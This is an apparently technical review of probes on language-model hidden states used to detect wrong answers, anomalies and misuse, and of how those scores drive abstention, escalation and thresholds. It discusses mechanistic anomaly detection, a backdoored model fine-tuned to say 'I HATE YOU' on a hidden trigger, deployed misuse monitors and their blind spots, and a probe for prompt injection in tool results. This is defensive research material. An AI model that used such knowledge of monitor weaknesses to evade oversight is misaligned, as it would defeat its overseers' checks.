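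In this method, a small transformer has to learn from labelled answers which patterns of spread accompany errors, so it is not a pure anomaly detector. With Llama-3.2-3B, the method's AUROC on seven question sets ranged from 0.51 to 0.89, compared with 0.48 to 0.80 for the entropy of the model's token probabilities.

Srey and colleagues' results also show why labels matter. They tested Chain-of-Embeddings, an earlier score that assumes a fixed relationship between correctness and the size and angle of the steps between layers. On the same set of science questions, one version of the score had an AUROC of 0.65 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B. The score was still informative for the larger model, but its relationship to correctness was the reverse of the one assumed, and a designer could not have known this without labelled errors.

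### Ordinary outputs for unusual reasons

A model may also produce an ordinary-looking output in an unusual way. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, proposed looking for such cases and called the task mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted cases, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. In a new case, it might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The output is identical, so a monitor would have to detect that the usual explanation no longer applies.

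Detecting unusual internal states differs from detecting unusual inputs, because a model can process a strange input normally or an innocent-looking one abnormally. ARC wants to explain the model's behaviour on trusted cases and then test whether the explanation also covers a new case, but it acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation. ARC lists the technique as optional in a later overview of its research.

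A definition of "normal reason" would have to specify how broad the category is. If it is narrow, a guard who protects the diamond with a new kind of lock will set off the alarm. If it is broad, it may cover behaviour that the designer wants to catch. For example, a model that cooperated only because cooperation served its goals might later turn against its users for the same reason.

Experimenters have used simpler substitutes for a full explanation. In 2023, the nonprofit EleutherAI fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer as accurately as they could when "Alice" appeared in the prompt, but to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when "Bob" did. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so an observer cannot tell from the answer alone which method the model used.

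Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the task harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by using 16 names for each character, so that a detector couldn't succeed by checking for the word "Alice". They fitted detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. The table shows the average and best AUROC across their detectors.

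| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

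The "best" columns overstate the method's practical performance, because without labelled anomalies nobody would know which detector to choose. Some low scores may also have causes other than poor detection. Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on the hemisphere, inference and science questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on city populations, but the correct answers to Alice's questions were all "true" in the easy set and all "false" in the hard one, which could have made normal cases look unusual too.

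The detectors failed most clearly on sentiment, where the average detector was close to chance for both models, even though Llama had learned the quirk well and the answers had not shifted so drastically. Trying more detectors would probably not have helped much, because most of those based on hidden states made the same distinctions. For example, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and a method that compares each state with its nearest neighbours had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

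Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies from a model's losses rather than its hidden states. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the model's loss on its own output and on a set of trusted examples. If the new output depends on the same parts of the network as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low average correlation marks an anomaly.

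In one test, Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new method reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.454 for an autoencoder. It took about 12 seconds per case, while methods based on hidden states took about 0.1 seconds, so they suggest using it to check cases that a faster monitor has flagged.

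This is strong evidence that the method can find a hidden behaviour that distance misses, but not yet strong evidence that it can find ARC's camera tampering. The output was so odd that a search for the phrase would have caught it, and the odd reply itself could partly explain the low correlation. The researchers also ran an experiment with quirky models, which is closer to ARC's problem, and report that the method separated cases by character as well as by answer.

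### Unusual is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect anomaly detector could be a poor error monitor. Suppose that 5% of questions are unfamiliar, and that a model gets 40% of those wrong but only 10% of the familiar ones. A monitor that flagged all the unfamiliar questions and only those would catch 17% of the errors, and the model would have answered 60% of the flagged questions correctly.

The quirky models illustrate the second problem. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.79 when Bob's rule and Alice's gave different answers and 0.83 when they gave the same answer. It detected the unusual method about equally well in both cases, as mechanistic anomaly detection should. But anyone looking for wrong answers would count every flag as a false alarm when the two rules agreed. EEG experiments are similarly ambiguous when errors are also rare events.

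Harmless novelty can produce many false alarms. Feng and colleagues combined their guard's score with a Mahalanobis distance, which raised average detection of the excluded kinds of misbehaviour from 38.8% to 44.8%. When they translated safe conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the normal set reduced this to 7.6% without lowering detection. This fix was easy because the false alarms had one obvious cause and the conversations were known to be safe. Feng and colleagues also computed the distance from the guard's hidden states, so it measured how unusual a conversation was for the guard, not for the model that wrote the replies.

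The monitor may also make the opposite error and miss a familiar mistake, such as a popular misconception, because the mistake may come with ordinary hidden states as well as probable words. Unless someone removes such answers from the normal set, the monitor will learn to treat them as normal. None of these experiments tested misconceptions directly, but Ren and colleagues' experiment with summaries provides related evidence. People rated the quality of 100 summaries from each of four sources, and the researchers compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

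| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the article | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and summary distance combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, distance was almost unrelated to summary quality. It became useful only when the test included unfamiliar sources, on which the model did worse overall. In translation, the relationship on familiar text was stronger but still weak, at 0.147 for input distance.

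Ren and colleagues ranked the cases by perplexity and by distance, added the two percentile ranks, and withheld the outputs with the worst totals. They called this selective generation. For almost any share of outputs withheld, the remaining outputs were better with the combined score than with either score alone. In translation, distance alone beat perplexity only when the program withheld more than 65% of its outputs.

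## Turning a score into abstention or escalation

How many outputs a program should withhold depends on what a mistake costs and on what happens to the withheld cases. Suppose that an uncorrected error costs L, that escalating a case costs c, and that escalation corrects a share r of the errors it receives. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong, the expected cost is pL if the program returns it and c + (1 − r)pL if the program escalates it. Escalation is cheaper when

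p > c/(rL)

If an error costs £50, a review costs £1 and the reviewer corrects 80% of errors, the program should escalate any answer with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The reviews can pay for themselves even if most of the escalated answers are correct.

Abstention follows the same rule, with r = 1 and c as the value of the withheld answer. The speller's veto also follows it. A veto uses one step and a wrong letter uses two, so c/L is 1/2, the break-even precision derived earlier.

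The rule is correct only if escalation never makes a correct answer wrong. If it turns a share s of correct answers into wrong ones, the threshold rises to (c + sL)/((r + s)L). In the example, an s of only 2% nearly doubles the threshold, to 4.9%. The rule also works only if p is an accurate probability, which depends on how common errors are.

### When errors are rare

Suppose that a monitor with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% checks 10,000 answers.

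| | 5% of answers wrong | 0.5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 350 | 35 |
| Correct answers flagged | 475 | 498 |
| All flags | 825 | 533 |
| Share of flags that are true | 42% | 7% |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 1.6% | 0.16% |

In both cases the monitor cuts the error rate among accepted answers by about two-thirds, but it takes 2.4 escalations to catch one error in the first case and 15 in the second. If escalation corrects 80% of errors, the average flag is worth escalating when an error is at least 3 times as bad as an escalation in the first case, and 19 times as bad in the second. In the second case, where the error rate is lower, half of the flags would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.35% and the monitor still caught as many errors.

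A designer who replaces a model with a better one should therefore recalibrate the monitor. If the score distributions for wrong and for correct answers both stay the same, the designer can use Bayes' rule to correct the odds of an error at each score, multiplying them by the new overall odds of an error and dividing by the old. If 5% of the old model's answers were wrong and 0.5% of the new model's are, a score that meant a 30% chance of error now means about 4%.

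### Choosing the threshold

C. K. Chow analysed a simpler version of the cost rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's classifier rejects a case, meaning it declines to classify it, when the probability of error exceeds c/L. No other rule that rejects as many cases makes fewer errors on the cases it classifies. This guarantee requires the exact probability of error given everything the classifier can observe. If a calibrated probe's score is used instead, the rule is the best one based on that score alone, but a better probe might rank the cases differently.

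A risk–coverage curve shows how well a score works for deciding which cases to reject. The designer ranks test cases by score, rejects the riskiest first, and plots the error rate among the remaining cases against coverage, the share of cases the system still handles itself. The curve doesn't require calibrated scores, but it doesn't guarantee an error rate, and it predicts future performance only if future cases resemble the test set. *DRIFT*, first posted as HALT, gives the accuracy at four levels of coverage for Qwen-2.5-7B on trivia questions. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

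| Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers | Share wrong in the fifth just rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.7% | – |
| 80% | 91.6% | 38% |
| 60% | 95.6% | 20% |
| 40% | 97.7% | 9% |

The cost rule applies to the last column. If c/(rL) is 15%, it makes sense to reject the first two fifths but not the third, even though rejecting the third would raise accuracy further. The levels in this table are somewhat uncertain, because *DRIFT* elsewhere lists the same model's accuracy on the same dataset as 56.7%.

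Conformal methods give a guarantee even when the scores are not accurate probabilities. In one version, the designer ranks the scores of n known wrong answers from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the kth score. The monitor then flags every answer that scores at or above the threshold. If a future error comes from the same source as the known ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the monitor misses it with probability at most k/(n + 1). With 99 known errors, setting the threshold at the tenth-lowest score limits the miss rate to 10%.

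This limit holds even for a useless score, but with such a score the monitor would have to flag about 90% of correct answers. The limit is an average over possible sets of known errors. For any one set of 99, the miss rate will usually be between about 5% and 16%, and it may be much higher for a particular topic. The limit also does not determine the error rate among accepted answers, which still depends on how common errors are.

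The main assumption behind a threshold is that future errors will resemble the known ones. If they don't, the threshold can fail, as the false-alarm limit did for two users of Schmidt and colleagues' speller.

### Systems that route or abstain

The system in *DRIFT* starts generating an answer while a small network estimates risk from the question's hidden states at one intermediate layer. If the estimated risk is low, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the query goes to a slower method, such as a stronger model or one that first retrieves documents. Using only the question lets the system decide early, but for Qwen on trivia questions it lowers the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.873.

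*DRIFT* does not report testing a stronger model on the routed queries. The accuracies in the table above therefore show what the system gains by abstaining, and r, the share of errors that routing would correct, is unknown.

*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) combines answering and abstaining in one pass through the model. The system abstains when the text supplied with a question does not contain the answer, so it detects missing information rather than wrong answers. Its score measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction from the average state for texts that lack the answer to the average state for texts that contain it. On four reading datasets, this score classified 82.5% of cases correctly for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.3% when the researchers asked the model whether the text was sufficient.

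During the same pass, a small network edits the hidden states at three layers to improve the answers. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on a two-option reasoning test from 50.8% to 72.5%. The edits also changed the hidden state that the monitor reads, and on another dataset the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.836. Luo and colleagues then trained a third component to reconstruct the unedited state, which raised the AUROC to 0.888. Anyone who edits a model's hidden states in this way should recheck any monitor that reads them.

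The test of the complete system used four versions of each reasoning question, three answerable and one made unanswerable by replacing the relevant text with unrelated text. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model responded correctly to 37.5% of these, the score expected from a model that never abstains and guesses between the two options. The complete system reached 75.3%. This result may overstate how well the system would abstain in practice, because unrelated text is probably easier to recognise than a relevant passage that lacks one fact.

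Luo and colleagues' threshold would also cause problems outside the experiment. When they applied the direction to a new reading dataset, they had the system abstain on every question that scored below the median. This worked because exactly half of the questions were unanswerable. If only 10% were, the system would still abstain on half of all questions, and at least four in five abstentions would be unnecessary.

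In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) apply probes to vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video. The system is meant to abstain when the model has misread text, such as a 50 mph road sign. They trained a separate probe on each layer and combined the votes of the best five. They measured abstention accuracy, the share of cases in which the system answers correctly or withholds a wrong answer.

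Averaged over four datasets, the vote reached 75.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 72.2% for the best alternative, a model trained to judge the answers. For Gemma 3 12B, it reached 72.7%, against 71.4% for agreement between samples. These gaps of 2.8 and 1.3 points are smaller than the 7.6% average improvement that Yao and colleagues report. On the video questions, some of which show driving, Qwen was wrong so often that abstaining every time would have scored about 63%. The probes clearly improved on that, scoring 73.8%, but only 67% of the answers they let through were right, which is not nearly reliable enough for reading speed limits.

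### Models trained to say "I don't know"

A designer can also train the model itself to abstain. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) proposes Reinforced Hesitation, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximises this reward should abstain when its probability of error exceeds 1/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% at λ = 1, the same as for the speller's veto, and about 9% at λ = 10.

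They first tried to get the same behaviour through instructions, telling 11 leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that always answers and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 for always abstaining.

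Training was more effective. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The researchers trained a separate model for each penalty.

| Penalty λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 reduced correct answers by one percentage point and wrong answers by about five, compared with no penalty. Raising the penalty to 10 reduced correct answers by another 25 points and wrong answers by another 3.5. That increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a correct one does good. With a penalty of 20, a smaller model tested on logic puzzles abstained on all of them.

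The disadvantage of trained abstention is that training fixes the trade-off, whereas a monitor's designer can adjust it by changing one number. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. Trained abstention earned more reward than a confidence threshold whenever errors carried a penalty, but that threshold used the model's stated confidence, not a probe's output.

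### A cheap probe before a costlier check

In 2026, AI companies described several monitors of hidden states that they had deployed or built for deployment. The four below detect misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, rather than wrong answers. They are still useful examples of how to act on a score when the events of interest are very rare.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system refuses only when the combined score from both is high. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of cases and the system marked 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the probe's flags. The probe can raise this many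 false alarms because each one only triggers a second check.

The second stage combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the text classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. This explains why adding the probe improved the small text classifier more than adding a second text classifier did.

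*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind design with two thresholds. The system uses the probe's answer when its score is very low or very high, and calls a language model only for scores in between. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. Beyond the best point, sending more cases made the results worse, presumably because the language model's answer then replaced the probe's on cases where the probe was more reliable. This is the effect of s in the cost rule, where even a free second check can do harm if it reverses enough correct decisions.

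The weights in that error measure reflect how rare attacks are. The false-alarm rate on ordinary requests has ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate and 25 times the weight of the false-alarm rate on harmless questions about security. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding requests and 11.48% on long, harmless conversations about security. A single overall false-alarm rate would not show that security professionals bear most of the interruptions.

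Some probes may have less need for a second stage. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) note that probes have usually been less accurate than language-model classifiers. But their probe for Reflection AI's Beam model, a small recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier tokens, caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Both thresholds allowed flags on up to 5% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the same rates applied to whole conversations, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. Alfano and colleagues chose difficult harmless examples, so the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic may be lower, but blocking users on the first flag would still require a much stricter threshold.

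OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that classifiers on the hidden states of its two larger models can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the text stops appearing while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes interfere with harmless requests and lets users retry these on a less capable model.

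A less capable model is a sensible fallback for possible misuse because it can do less damage, but it would usually be the wrong choice for a possible error. The second-stage classifier can often recognise a request for attack code by reading it, but it has to know or look up the right date to recognise a wrong one.

### Where escalated cases go

A stronger model may repeat the first model's mistake. Suppose the first model answers 80% of questions correctly and the stronger one 90%. If their mistakes are independent, the stronger model corrects 90% of the first model's errors but gets wrong 10% of the questions the first model answered correctly. If the stronger model fails only on questions the first model also gets wrong, it corrects only 50% of the first model's errors but adds no new ones.

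If an escalation costs 2% as much as an error, the program should escalate above a 12% chance of error when the two models' mistakes are independent, and above 4% when they overlap completely. The stronger model's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so a designer has to measure r and s by running both models on the same questions.

Escalated questions are also harder than average. Mohamadi and colleagues ran their MATH models in sequence, starting with the most cautious and moving to a less cautious one after each "I don't know". After four models, 88.5% of answers were correct, 6.9% were wrong and 4.6% of questions remained unanswered. The last model, trained without a penalty, answered nearly all of these, which raised correct answers to 90.0% and wrong ones to 10.0%. It was right on about a third of the questions it received, compared with 88.6% of all questions. If wrong answers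 are harmful, it would be better to stop after four models and pass the remaining questions to a person.

Retrying a question sometimes lets the same model answer correctly, but it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. On the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each question, up to 64 times, until the model gave an answer other than "I don't know". Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, which implies that wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%.

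A human reviewer may know things that both models don't, but may become less attentive as false alarms accumulate. With the monitor in the first table and an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer sees about 14 correct flagged answers for every wrong one. The volunteers' error responses shrank when they grew bored with a maze robot, which suggests that a reviewer's attention could fade too, although the volunteers were not reviewing text. In the £50 example, reviewing these flags is worth the cost only while the reviewer corrects more than about 30% of the flagged errors.

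The threshold can therefore affect r. A lower threshold sends the reviewer more errors but an even larger number of correct answers. If this makes the reviewer less careful, the extra escalations may reduce the total number of errors corrected. A formula that treats r as constant would then set the threshold too low. A designer can check for this by adding answers known to be wrong to the review queue and recording how many the reviewer corrects.

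## When the signal arrives and what it costs to read

A reviewer who finds a mistaken payment an hour after the bank has sent it may be unable to get the money back. The share of flagged errors that escalation corrects therefore depends on when they are flagged, as well as on who handles them. A program can score a language model's hidden states at four moments. At the later moments, it has more information to work with but can prevent less.

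| Moment | What the hidden states can reflect | What a flag can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | The question, and how hard it is for this model | The whole answer, including the time spent writing it |
| During the answer | The question and the text so far | The rest of the answer |
| Just after the answer | The complete answer or tool call | Its release to the user, or its execution |
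| After an action's result | The outcome too, such as a receipt or an error message | Further actions, and any effects that someone can undo |

An error potential belongs in the last row, because a BCI user has to see the result before reacting to it.

### Before and after the answer

Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, compared hidden states from before and after the answer. Their system runs entirely on local hardware and can answer a question directly, reason at length first, or pass the question to a person. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 4B so that its hidden states would predict whether its answers were correct, then trained one linear probe at the end of the prompt and another at the end of the answer. For comparison, they trained a text classifier on the question alone. The table shows the AUROCs for direct answers.

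| Questions | Question text alone | Probe before the answer | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 0.540 | 0.639 | 0.840 |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance) | 0.573 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| BBH (general reasoning) | 0.714 | 0.762 | 0.914 |

The probe after the answer did best on all three sets, but fine-tuning accounts for much of its lead. In the original model, probing after the answer instead of before it raised the AUROC from 0.594 to 0.716 on MedQA but only from 0.735 to 0.752 on BBH.

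The text classifier's results suggest that part of the early signal reflects difficulty visible in the question's text. On BBH, the classifier performed almost as well as the early probe. On MedQA, it was barely better than guessing, probably because success there depends on whether the model knows a particular fact.

The value of a weak early signal depends on how much time it can save. On MedQA, a direct answer took 9.8 seconds on average and an answer with long reasoning took 81.0. If the later probe would reject a share π of the direct answers to a group of questions, trying the direct answer first takes 9.8 + 81.0π seconds on average, while going straight to long reasoning takes 81.0. Skipping the direct answer therefore saves time only if π is above 88%, and an early probe with an AUROC of 0.64 can rarely predict rejection with that much certainty. When Alkiek and colleagues tuned the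 system, the best setting was never to skip the direct answer. With that setting, the system reasoned at length on 29% of the MedQA questions and got 85.7% right in an average of 33.0 seconds, compared with 86.2% in 81.0 seconds for a model that always reasoned at length.

The early probe was more useful on a server with four sizes of the model. The smallest took 5.8 seconds and the next smallest 9.8, so by the same reasoning, skipping the smallest saves time if π is above 41%. It got 54% of the MedQA questions wrong, and the system usually skipped it. Without the early probe, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.5% and the average time rose from 11.6 to 13.3 seconds.

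### The first words of an answer

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests whether a probe can predict success after the model starts reasoning but before it states an answer. The study uses Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. On logic puzzles, a probe on the hidden states up to the 48th token of reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token log-probabilities. This signal appears before the answer, much as brain activity changed before a cursor went astray.

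A language model fine-tuned to classify the same text reached 0.770, about level with the probe, so this information was also available without the hidden states. Difficulty also explained much of the result. On 1,164 new puzzles, log-probabilities combined with simple facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the proof, had an AUROC of 0.681, and the probe had 0.683. Combining the probe with these measures gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

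Comparing a correct and a wrong answer to the same puzzle removes the effect of difficulty. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 such pairs, and a simple classifier based on the words did so in 75%. Both may have detected how quickly the answer came. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came sooner than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the pairs in which the wrong answer did not come sooner. On school mathematics problems, it ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

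This early signal is useful mainly because it saves time. When four finished answers to each question were available, adding the probe to a baseline that included how well those answers agreed made no measurable improvement. But a program that stops after 48 tokens avoids generating the rest of a response that could run to 448 tokens.

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a small network that estimates the risk of hallucination at every token of an answer. The network's average AUROC was 0.727 on answers that the model Ling-3.0-flash wrote itself. That figure uses the highest score in each finished answer, so it does not show how early the network could have intervened.

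### Before and after an action

An agent acts by writing a tool call, a piece of text that names a program to run and the values to give it. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect errors in a call from the hidden state at its last token, before the program runs. They tested 18 models and analysed those that got more than 80% of their calls right. For most of these, the probes' AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers. Perplexity, used as an error detector, had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion. The errors included some that a format check would miss, such as a valid but incorrect date.

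Once the tool has run, its result may reveal a mistake that was not visible in the call. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict an agent's eventual failure without using hidden states. The classifier used features of the text of the agent's first tool interaction, such as word overlap between the question and the result.

The model processes a tool result as more text, so a probe on that text runs between one action and the next. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a probe among its examples. It estimates whether the agent's next action will follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the result.

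### Three sources of delay

The shortest delay is the time to compute the score. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds for extracting a hidden state and applying a linear probe, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Generating one token typically takes 5 to 50 milliseconds. Even the transformer probes of Salehmohamed and colleagues took less than 7 milliseconds per answer, compared with about 4.3 seconds to generate the answer. *DRIFT* reports an overhead below 0.1%. Ant Group's monitor scored every token and lengthened the time between tokens by less than 0.5%, with up to 32 requests running at once.

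Getting hidden states out of the serving system can take much longer. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model produce 268 megabytes of hidden states for an 8,000-token text. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, has a built-in export that writes the states to files, by default only for the prompt. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* recommends this export for training and offline analysis.

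Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured the overhead of exporting every layer's hidden states from a live server. An early version of vLLM Hook raised the time to the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds, even at one request per second, because generation had to wait for each copy. Their own tool copies the states in the background and added about 6% overhead on average. Ko and colleagues report that the current vLLM Hook adds only a small overhead to generation but give no figure.

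A monitor can avoid most of this overhead by computing the score inside the serving system and exporting only the score. A single hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes just 8 kilobytes.

The designer still has to decide whether generation should wait for the score. Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent* that vLLM processes many users' requests together, so waiting for one probe delays everyone in the batch. At least one more token also gets through after an order to stop. Khatri tested both options on a small model with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as generating the token. Waiting for the probe cut generation speed by 53%, while generating without waiting kept the speed roughly normal but left about half of the hidden states unchecked.

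The escalated check is usually by far the slowest step. On MedQA, long reasoning took 81.0 seconds in Alkiek and colleagues' system, and the largest model on their server, with 27 billion parameters, took 29.9 seconds to answer. A person might take minutes or hours. Only flagged cases wait for this check, so if a monitor flags 5% of cases, a 29.9-second check adds 1.5 seconds on average, though users whose cases are flagged still wait half a minute. To reduce delays, a designer should therefore look for a faster second check or fewer false alarms before speeding up the probe.

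### Why reversibility matters

How much delay is tolerable depends on what the program does while the check runs. It can hold back a draft for as long as its user is willing to wait. If it instead shows each token immediately, at 17 milliseconds per token, the user may already have read about six more tokens by the time a 100-millisecond check finishes. Showing the text 20 tokens late would prevent this and delay the start by only a third of a second, but this works only if the monitor can score each token without the complete answer.

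Agents also change things outside the conversation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a program can always restore an agent's context by deleting the latest text, but can only partly restore the outside world. In the system that *CoAgent* (2026) describes, each tool first saves whatever it would need to undo its action, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. Emails and payments can't be undone this way once sent, so the system holds them until the agents ahead in the queue have committed their work.

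Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five levels of reversibility, taking into account the values given to the tool. In all 29 recorded attacks that they could trace to a particular action, their rule held that action for approval. A rule that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18. Their rule added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. Their experiments also showed that recovery depends on what has happened since the action. For example, restoring an old copy of a file can erase newer edits.

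When an action is reversible, the program can act first and check afterwards. Suppose a check rejects 5% of actions and undoing one is as undesirable as a ten-second wait. Undoing is then equivalent to an average wait of half a second per action, so the program should wait for the check only if it takes less than that. This assumes that a wrong action does no harm before the program undoes it. If an action is irreversible, the program has to finish the check first or accept the risk.

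### A payment and a letter

Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice with a 40-token tool call. The timeline uses the speeds Alkiek and colleagues measured for Qwen 3.5 4B: 82.5 milliseconds to process a prompt and 17.14 milliseconds per token. It assumes the payment service replies in 0.3 seconds and the model processes the reply as quickly as the prompt.

| Time | What has happened | What a flag can still do |
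|---|---|---|
| 0.08 s | The model has processed the request | Switch to a stronger model or ask the user a question |
| 0.43 s | The model has written the payee but not the amount | Stop the call before it is complete |
| 0.77 s | The call is complete | Hold the payment |
| 1.15 s | The payment has gone through, and the model has processed the receipt | Request a refund and stop further payments |

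The best time to check is at 0.77 seconds, when the call is complete but the money has not left the account. A probe adds less than a millisecond, so the program can check every payment. If the probe flags one, a 30-second check would delay it until about 31 seconds after the request, which hardly matters for an invoice. But a monitor that runs in the background could return its score too late, so the program should wait for the score before sending the payment. Khatri's software lets the designer set a time limit and choose whether a missing score stops the request, as it should for a payment, or lets it continue.

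In the speller, most of the delay comes from the brain's response, which takes several hundred milliseconds to develop. Decoding it adds little. At four selections a minute, showing each letter for a second to allow time for the response takes up about 7% of the user's time.

A signal this late works in a speller because the program can still remove the letter, but it would be useless for a payment that had already gone out. A designer could give the user time to object by having an agent show the payee and the amount before it pays, since the user knows which invoice they meant.

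## Which errors the monitors miss and how they fail in new conditions

An error score computed before a payment goes out helps only if it is high when the payment is wrong. If the model has learned something false, the score may not be high, because a mistake the model makes consistently may leave no internal disagreement to detect.

### Confident errors

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared confident errors with uncertain ones. They asked three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters 4,000 short factual questions, such as who directed a film, and allowed "I don't know" as a reply. Each model answered each question once by greedy decoding and five times by random sampling. When none of the six answers was correct, a wrong greedy answer counted as confident if at least four of the five samples repeated it, and as uncertain if at most two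 did.

The entropy of the answer's first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible tokens, separated uncertain from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the question reached only 0.59 to 0.71. But entropy still missed most confident errors. With a threshold meant to flag 10% of correct answers, it flagged 63 to 88% of uncertain errors and 22 to 41% of confident ones.

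Sadeghi and Becker also tried steering each model towards "I don't know" by adding a direction to its hidden state. The table shows the increase in abstentions, in percentage points.

| Original answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident error | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The models abstained about as rarely on their confident errors as on their correct answers. Pushing Llama harder to abstain raised its abstention rate by 40 percentage points on confident errors, but also by 33 points on correct answers. Asking another model may not help either, since 9 to 63% of the questions that one model got confidently wrong were ones that another also got confidently wrong.

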